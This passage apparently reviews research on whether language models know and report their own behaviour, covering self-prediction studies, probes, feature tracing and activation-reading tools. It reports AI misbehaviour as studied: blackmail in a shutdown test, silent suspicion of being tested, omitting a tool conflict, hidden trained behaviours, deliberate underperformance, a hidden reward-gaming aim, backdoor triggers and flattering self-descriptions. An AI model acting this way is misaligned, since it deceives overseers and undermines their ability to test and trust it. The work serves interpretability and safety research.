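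Agarwal also added 20 examples of the right answer to the 900 training recipes. The model still listed only 0.16 of the five banned ingredients on average. It did better on the more leading question, naming at least one of the five 43% of the time. The experiment used one small model and one set of rules. The results are compatible with those of Betley and colleagues, since it may be easier for a model to say that it takes risks than to list five particular things it never mentions.

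### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model that describes itself correctly may be drawing on general knowledge of AI systems. To show that it knows something about itself in particular, researchers have to compare its description with an outside observer's.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had two models predict the answers of one of them. They asked a model about answers it had not yet given, such as whether its next number in the series "1, 4, 6" would be odd or even, or what the second letter of its reply would be. At first the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. After the researchers fine-tuned each model on thousands of correct predictions about itself, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of material rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

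The researchers also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B's behaviour, using as many examples of that behaviour as Llama itself was trained on. Llama still predicted its own behaviour better, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself tended to shift towards the new behaviour, even though they had not trained it to predict that behaviour.

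*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues for a similar standard, that a model counts as introspecting only if it judges its own states more accurately than another model with the same outside information. Its example is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A wild, rambling sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, so a model that works out its own temperature from one has shown no special access to itself.

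By this standard, Binder and colleagues have good evidence that models have some special access to themselves, though it may be of an ordinary kind. If someone asks you whether the next number you say will be odd or even, you can think of a number and check. Binder and colleagues suggest that models do something similar: they work out their answer internally, then read off the property they were asked about. A model could do this without knowing anything about how it generally behaves. In their experiments, the method failed for longer outputs, such as stories.

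In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models know their own general tendencies, using twelve versions of nine models and nine tests of behaviour. One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. Others measured behaviours such as cheating for points, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's booking rules. Each test covered several situations. For example, a model might give in more often on questions about law than on questions about physics. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model how often it would do such things in each situation, then correlated its answers with what it actually did.

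They also asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", to check whether a model's self-description is specific to itself. If a model has special knowledge of its own tendencies, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general.

| What the model saw | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
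|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage. The average of what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24, when all of them saw the exact questions). The average of how other models behaved predicted it better still, at 0.53. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own past results, its predictions scored 0.19, while those of a different model given the same results scored 0.28.

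This is much like Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of participants with onlookers, where the two groups might have agreed because both were right. Blandfort and Pawar can rule out that explanation because they also measured the behaviour, and the models' predictions were mostly poor.

Each model's answers fit its own behaviour only slightly better than that of other models (0.27 against 0.25). The difference should have been much larger if the models knew themselves and answered the question about AI agents in general by imagining what they would do, as people often do when asked how others would react. In that case, the answers to both questions would have fit a model's behaviour equally well even though it knew itself.

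The apparent advantage of the general question in the first row of the table is less certain. Both versions addressed the model as "you" when describing the situation. When the researchers rewrote the description without "you", the correlations were 0.07 for the question about the model itself and 0.06 for the general one. So leaving the model out of the question does no harm, but it doesn't reliably help either.

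Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. In the tests where a high rate is harmful, models that read only a description put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. In a test of school and university knowledge, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate higher. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to a user who insisted on a wrong answer, whatever the subject, though it predicted the same for a capable AI assistant. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of the two rates after seeing their final results, so it deserves a little less weight than their main findings.

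A model can't show self-knowledge on a test where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in the knowledge test was specific to a model, compared with up to 97% in the tests of agents that use tools. The models also described themselves poorly in the agent tests, but some of those tests had only seven situations to predict, so their correlations are rough. Three of the strongest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller models.

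Models may still have a little self-knowledge. When they saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves added a little information to what other models' behaviour already revealed. Blandfort and Pawar point out that this extra information could also come from reading the questions carefully.

These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar repeated that team's training on four models and got large improvements. Llama 3.3 70B went from 46% to 74% correct at predicting single answers, but the correlation for its general tendencies only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model's answer is already present in its activations as it reads the question, so training only has to teach it to report the answer. But how often it would give in across hundreds of conversations isn't present anywhere at any one moment. People asked how often they interrupt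 others can at least try to remember, but a model usually has no memory of its earlier conversations.

Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved predictions of the kind it had practised. The training also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved beforehand.

### Saying it without using it

Models can also do the opposite and fail to act on something they can answer questions about. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) had 28 language models and ten people play a game in which two teams watch objects go in and out of containers in a room. At the end of a turn, someone has to name what is in one of the containers, and a correct answer earns a point. Before that, the player may give up half a point to tell someone what is in a container or to ask someone, or may pass without losing any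 points.

Suppose the player's teammate sees an apple go into the bag and leaves the room, and an opponent then swaps the apple for a ball. If the teammate has to say what is in the bag, the player should tell him. If the teammate had stayed and watched the swap, the player should pass and save the half point.

Ackerman also showed models the same scenes and asked them directly who knew what. The table shows the results for the seven weakest models available for this test, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

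| | Answered the question correctly | Chose the right move |
|---|---|---|
| Does the teammate know what is in the container? | 86.4% | 44.0% |
| Does the player know? | 73.8% | 39.3% |

A model that always picked the same one of the two sensible moves would have been right half the time. So these models usually knew whether the teammate needed telling, but that knowledge didn't help them decide whether to tell him. Ryle described a similar case, a chess player who could recite every maxim and still played badly.

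Choosing a move is harder than answering yes or no because it also involves the rules and the costs. To locate the difficulty, Ackerman replaced the story with a plain list of what each player knew. Six of the seven weak models showed no consistent improvement, which suggests that they had trouble using the knowledge to choose a move. Stronger models did well with the list, so the game itself was not too confusing. In most experiments on tacit knowledge, people fail at reporting because it is harder than acting, but here the models failed at acting, which was the harder test.

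The stronger models had a different weakness. They correctly answered 95% of the questions about the teammate's knowledge but only 61.5% of those about their own, which, oddly, was worse than the weak models. In a typical scene, the player sees an apple go into the box, then leaves while the others stay. The others may have moved the apple since, so the player should ask the teammate. GPT-5 passed instead of asking when it had to move at once, but asked when it could reason in writing first. No model did much better than chance on such scenes without written reasoning, but some matched the human players with it. Without the reasoning, these models could neither say that their knowledge might be out of date nor act on it, so this is not a gap between what they could say and what they could do.

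### What questioning can establish

A model that says it would never lie might know that it would and be hiding this. When people may be reluctant to admit a habit, survey researchers give some of them a list of harmless habits and others the same list plus the embarrassing one, and ask only how many apply. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people have the embarrassing habit, though nobody has admitted to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on six models with four of their tests, and the estimates did not correlate with the models' behavior. So the models were probably not hiding much self-knowledge, or at least none that this method can detect. But a model that consistently misreports what it knows gives the same answers as one that is sincerely wrong, so questions alone can't always distinguish them.

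A model's statement that it "would not do that" is therefore weak evidence for someone deciding whether to trust it with a task. The best evidence is how the model behaves in the situation in question, followed by how similar models have behaved. If asking is the only option, it is better to describe the exact situation and ask what AI agents in general would do, because the answer will be about as accurate and less flattering to the model.

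Questions are more useful when researchers can check the answer, as with a word, a fact or the model's next reply. As with people, one correct answer shows that the model can state what it knows, unless the question gave the answer away, but failure never fully shows that it can't, even after hints and time to reason in writing. Researchers can do little beyond questioning to settle this in a person, but they can also read a model's activations.

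## Looking inside a model for what it does not say

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model had used a different method.

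The researchers had built a stand-in for parts of the model out of "features", units that each respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features led to the answer. The computation went roughly like this:

1. Some features register how each number ends, and others register roughly how big it is.
2. A feature for "6 plus 9" activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
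3. At the same time, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activates a feature for sums near 92.
4. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

No step involves carrying a 1. To check this account, the researchers reversed the features for the 6 in 36, and the model answered 98, as expected if the size estimate stayed the same and the last digit now came from 9 + 9 = 18. But when they reversed the features for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning. So the account is incomplete, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short questions.

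The "6 plus 9" feature also works outside arithmetic. In a list of citations, the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. It predicted 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, it predicted 1998. So a single internal state contributes to many abilities, as Evans and Davies required for tacit knowledge of a rule.

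The model was probably not lying when it said it carried the 1. To lie, it would need some access to its real method, and nothing in these results suggests that it has any. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. If so, its answer is closer to a confabulation, like that of the shoppers who said they chose a pair of stockings for its knit when all the pairs were identical.

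The model's reply can also be read more charitably, as a good justification of 95. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" usually wants to see a method that gives the right answer, and carrying the 1 is such a method. The reply is inaccurate as a report of what happened inside the model, though not entirely, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9.

Still, the reply is almost no evidence of how the model adds, because a model with another method would presumably give the same reply. Other models seem to use other methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and appear to add by rotating them, much as people add hours on a clock face. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes models with separate groups of neurons for separate digits of the answer. According to *A Polyphonic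 Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums as for working out which month comes six months after August.

### Rewarding what sounds right

The problem of getting a model to report what it represents is older than these experiments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. People use its predictions to choose plans whose results look good. Some plans might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering, but the people choosing a plan see only the predicted pictures. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

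Rewarding a model for answers that human judges approve of does not ensure that it tells the truth. Suppose the judges grade 1,000 answers and are wrong about 20 of the questions. A model that always tells the truth earns approval 980 times, while a model that says whatever the judges believe earns it 1,000 times. If the judges made no mistakes, both models would earn approval 1,000 times, and *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training would then favor neither policy. The two models would give different answers only later, on questions that the judges can't answer, which are the ones people most need the model's help with.

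A judge who learned sums at school would probably approve of "carried the 1" and might mark down the real method as nonsense. Nobody has shown that this explains Haiku's answer, and imitating textbooks could have been enough to produce it. But a model trained on such judgments has the information and isn't hiding it, yet what it says depends on what people expect to hear, so it doesn't fit neatly under either "cannot say" or "will not say".

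### Information that a model has but may not use

A probe offers a way round the model's words. The researcher collects activations from cases where the answer is known and looks for weights w and a constant b such that

score = w · h + b

is high when the activations h come from a "yes" case and low otherwise. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to pick out correct answers that a model never gave in 1,000 attempts.

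However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Rossion and Taubert made this objection to reading faces from monkeys' brain cells, and it applies at least as strongly here. If the question mentions Texas, a probe can probably find "Texas" in the activations whether or not that information affects the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing that information inside the model and checking how the output changes. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas become active before it answers "Austin". When Anthropic replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step of identifying the state, because the answer changed to the new state's capital.

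In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions that always began by saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This raised the rate at which the three main models chose that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when the models explained their choices, three of the four tested gave the expert's opinion as a reason at most 1.8% of the time, and the fourth did so 6.4% of the time.

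Reading more explanations won't settle whether the model ignores the expert's opinion when it writes an explanation or uses the opinion without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations (a set of weights like a probe's) that showed which option the expert had named, and altered the activations along it while the model was explaining itself. In the strongest case, the direction predicted the option with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Altering the activations along it also had a larger effect than altering them along a random direction with similar geometry.

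Eftekharizadeh then repeated the whole procedure with scrambled labels, so that the resulting direction had nothing to do with which option the expert had named. This direction produced 61–76% of the original effect, so most of the apparent evidence came from disturbing the model in a sensitive place. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the expert's opinion is "not established", since the explanation might depend on that opinion by some other route. The fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits being compared differed in size.

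Comparing the models' answers with and without the expert's opinion was enough to show that the opinion had influenced them, just as behaviour alone had revealed the effect of the stockings' position. Researchers needed measurements from inside the models only to investigate why the models' explanations clashed with their behaviour.

### Turning activations into sentences

Probes also have the drawback that researchers must already know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that produces a description without a question. It uses two modules, both built from copies of the model under study:

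- The verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor sees only the description and produces its best guess, ĥ, at the original activation.

Training makes the guess as close to the original as possible by reducing the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

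fraction explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the fraction is 0.7. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This is like the test in which a son describes his mother to a stranger, except that the stranger has to draw her rather than pick her out of a crowd. Between 20% and 40% of the variance is lost. Some of that may be impossible to put into words, but the descriptions are also limited to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and better training might recover more.

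The loss doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people. The two modules could develop a private code in which, say, the number of commas carries the information. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the modules on ordinary summaries. Afterwards they reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

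The researchers also tested whether editing a description changes what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description from the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. In that description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

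Adding anything mouse-like to the activations might make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model was planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and shifted the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. This is better evidence that the description reflected something the model was using. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

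### Suspecting a test without saying so

Developers test how models behave when they have a chance to do harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test, but the verbalizer's description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

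Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in another test, of destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs in 16% of cases that the model suspected it was being tested, though it never said so. The descriptions showed the same signs for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and for less than 1% of real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

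The comparison with real conversations is important because of how the researchers counted. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the whole transcript if even one mentioned a test. If a single description had a 0.1% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in a transcript would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The low rate for real conversations suggests that mistakes are not that common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that signs of suspicion became more common when they pushed the activations towards "this is a test", and generally less common when they made the tests more realistic.

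Some of this may not amount to suspicion. One description that counted was "Consistent with swebench task format". A model might represent that a problem looks like one from a familiar collection without concluding that anyone is testing it now, just as a teacher can recognise an exam question in a textbook.

In the blackmail test, the descriptions mentioned suspicion of a test less often than the model itself did. The researchers think this is because they sampled only 50 points from responses thousands of tokens long. But even descriptions taken right next to the words where the model said it suspected a test didn't mention the suspicion. Anyone relying on the descriptions alone would have missed something the model said openly.

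When the model didn't mention its suspicion, it wasn't necessarily hiding it, since nobody had asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a follow-up question might work too. They prefer their method partly because a question could prompt the model to reconsider the whole conversation and reach a new conclusion, and partly because the model might answer dishonestly.

Another of their cases is closer to concealment. They asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, and rigged the tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and tracing the features confirmed this. When it gave the answer, the descriptions also referred to deception and to something being incorrect.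 Earlier descriptions had not, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The model could easily have stated this discrepancy, unlike its real method of adding 36 and 59.

### Descriptions with invented details

The verbalizer is itself a language model, and some of its descriptions contain made-up details. One description of the rabbit poem quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Its description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

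Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details. Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring points in the text were also more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not reliably enough to check single claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

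The researchers could establish this by checking whether the text mentioned a white jacket, but they can't look up whether the model really represented a scenario as constructed. The verbalizer may be more or less reliable about the model's reasoning than about the text. Anthropic therefore recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

### Questions put to the activations

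Activation oracles, which Anthropic described in 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their training includes answering questions about a model's hidden instructions (to talk like a pirate, for example), answering yes/no questions about a text, and guessing which words came just before or after a certain point. After this training, an investigator can ask them any question about the activations.

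One test used a model trained to play the game Taboo. The model gave hints about a secret word but never said it, even when asked directly. The researchers took activations from the point where the model was about to reply and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or outperformed the best earlier method in three of four tests of uncovering something a model had learned in fine-tuning. In the fourth, asking the model itself suitable questions revealed more of the secret.

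The Taboo model is a fairly pure case of "will not say". The answer is one word, which the model needs to choose its hints, and the researchers know that training taught the model to withhold it. An oracle that recovers the word shows that the model doesn't withhold it out of ignorance.

With an ordinary model, the oracle may draw conclusions that the model has not. Suppose a model has picked up several clues that a user is Irish but has never drawn that conclusion. Anthropic warns that an oracle could make the inference itself and report it as something the model thinks.

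A leading question can also influence an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that simple changes in wording shifted the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points. The oracles also sometimes invented confident explanations. The autoencoder's descriptions have an advantage here, because a verbalizer's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's yes to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

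### Training a model to describe its habits

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a model to describe its own habits. They made hundreds of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each version describe its habit when asked. Afterwards they attached the same adapter to new versions with habits it had not been trained on.

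They tested the adapter on 56 models, each of which had a hidden behaviour and had been trained not to confess to it. An automated investigator made ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. The guesses included the right one 59% of the time when the investigator used the adapter and 53% of the time when it used the next best tool.

Another test used a model with 52 odd preferences, all serving a hidden aim of getting high scores from the system that rates AI answers in training. With the adapter, the model admitted to 16 of the preferences, compared with two without it, but it never stated the aim. This shows that a model may be able to list some of its habits without saying what they have in common. In a test on a similar model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an investigator using natural language autoencoders discovered the aim in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without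 them, according to Anthropic. The autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of preferences it found. The two tests used different models and procedures, so they don't show which method is better.

The adapter also produces many false confessions. Two of the test models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and with the adapter they reported doing so in 33% of their answers. Models with other hidden behaviours also reported deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of theirs. A single such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming. If an auditor first puts the odds at 1 to 10, the report raises them to about 1 to 5.

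Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the model already had, because a tiny adapter is enough. On a smaller model, the simplest kind of adapter, attached to a single layer, achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Their view is plausible, since so few extra numbers could hardly contain descriptions of habits the adapter wasn't trained on. But this doesn't show that the model could have described those habits without the adapter. Someone who recognises his raincoat by its sleeve might be unable to describe it until he has had a short lesson in tailors' vocabulary.

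### When a self-report counts as introspection

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The report must be faithful, meaning it matches what the model does, and grounded, meaning it arises from the process it describes. The paper looks for grounding by checking whether the report and the decision share the same computation.

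They trained a model, Qwen3-32B, to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with secret preferences about five features of some product. Suppose Gregor Samsa gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −40 when he buys a washing machine. With each feature on a scale from 0 to 1, a machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.5 scores

−100 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.5 = −40

and one with noise 0.6 and price 0.1 scores −64, so he takes the first. The model saw only which option was right. Later, in separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighed each feature. The table shows correlations for two stages of the same training.

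| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reported weights and the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The early version of the model acts on preferences that it reports poorly. With further practice at choosing, its reports become accurate, although nobody trained it to report its preferences. In Anderson's theory of the learner driver, by contrast, practice makes knowledge harder to state.

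The explanation may be where the model stores the information. A language model processes text through a series of layers. When the researchers removed parts of what the model had learned, layer by layer, they found that the late version depended on layers five or six places earlier than the early version did. They suspect that the parts of the model that put things into words can't use information stored too late in the series. In support of this, a smaller model that couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training became much better at it when they confined the training to its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. This is some of the clearest evidence that an agent can be unable to state what it knows because of where the knowledge is stored.

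But when the researchers let the model reason in writing before it answered, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. It may have imagined some choices and worked out the weights from them, as someone might recall a PIN by going through the motions of typing it. So even the early version could report more than its quick answers suggested.

To test for grounding, the researchers made 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character. In each pair, one model built on the late version and gave faithful reports, and the other built on the early version and did not. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing (d) and to reporting (r), and compared the two patterns:

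similarity = (d · r) / (‖d‖ ‖r‖)

On a scale where identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0, the faithful models averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. In another check, the researchers switched on only the parts most important for one task and tested the model on the other task. The unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the faithful ones to recover the same share of the effect.

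The measure can't yet show whether a single model is faithful. Scores for the faithful models had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a faithful model one standard deviation below average would score 0.08, the same as the average unfaithful one. All the faithful models also came from the late version, so the longer training might explain part of the difference. Two tasks can also share parts for trivial reasons, such as recognising the character's name, and Eftekharizadeh's results with scrambled labels show that such overlap can be misleading. Atkinson and colleagues reduced this problem by starting with a model that could already do both tasks and measuring only the weights added for the new character.

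Even so, the criterion can separate cases that look the same under questioning. A faithful model with a low similarity score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right account for the wrong reason. A model that did add by carrying would also be a correct confabulator if its output described carrying only because textbooks do. But if models predict their next answer by working it out internally, as Binder and colleagues suggest, those predictions would probably count as grounded.

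A response can also be grounded in a real internal state and still mislead. Anthropic found that Claude declines by default to answer questions about people, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. Whether Claude says it doesn't know therefore depends on whether the name is familiar, not on whether it has the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it confidently named one that he hadn't written.

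Access to its own internals may still give a model an advantage in explaining itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether models can learn to describe their internal workings, and whether they describe their own better than those of other models. Atkinson and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model needs much less training data to explain itself than to explain another model.

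### Unable or unwilling

If a model represents something it doesn't say, the easiest next step is to ask the model about it. If the model denies it, an investigator can attach an introspection adapter both to that model and to a version that never learned the behaviour in question. If only the first model then reports the behaviour, the report probably reflects something it had learned. The test doesn't show whether the model had been unwilling or unable to report the behaviour before, because the adapter may have removed either obstacle.

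Knowing how the model was trained helps more. Researchers can call the Taboo model unwilling because they rewarded it for not revealing the word. Nobody gave the early version in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment any reason to hide its preferences, so its poor reports are better evidence of inability, at least when it had to answer immediately.

Some knowledge may escape every method that works through words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off. A model might be unable to state its trigger even though other techniques can detect it in the activations. A verbalizer built from a copy of that model could have the same blind spot, so its failure to name the trigger would add little evidence beyond the model's own failure. A probe doesn't depend on the model's ability to describe anything. If a probe found the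 trigger and removing that information stopped the behaviour, but questions, adapters and verbalizers all failed to name the trigger, researchers would have a strong case that the model acts on something it cannot state.
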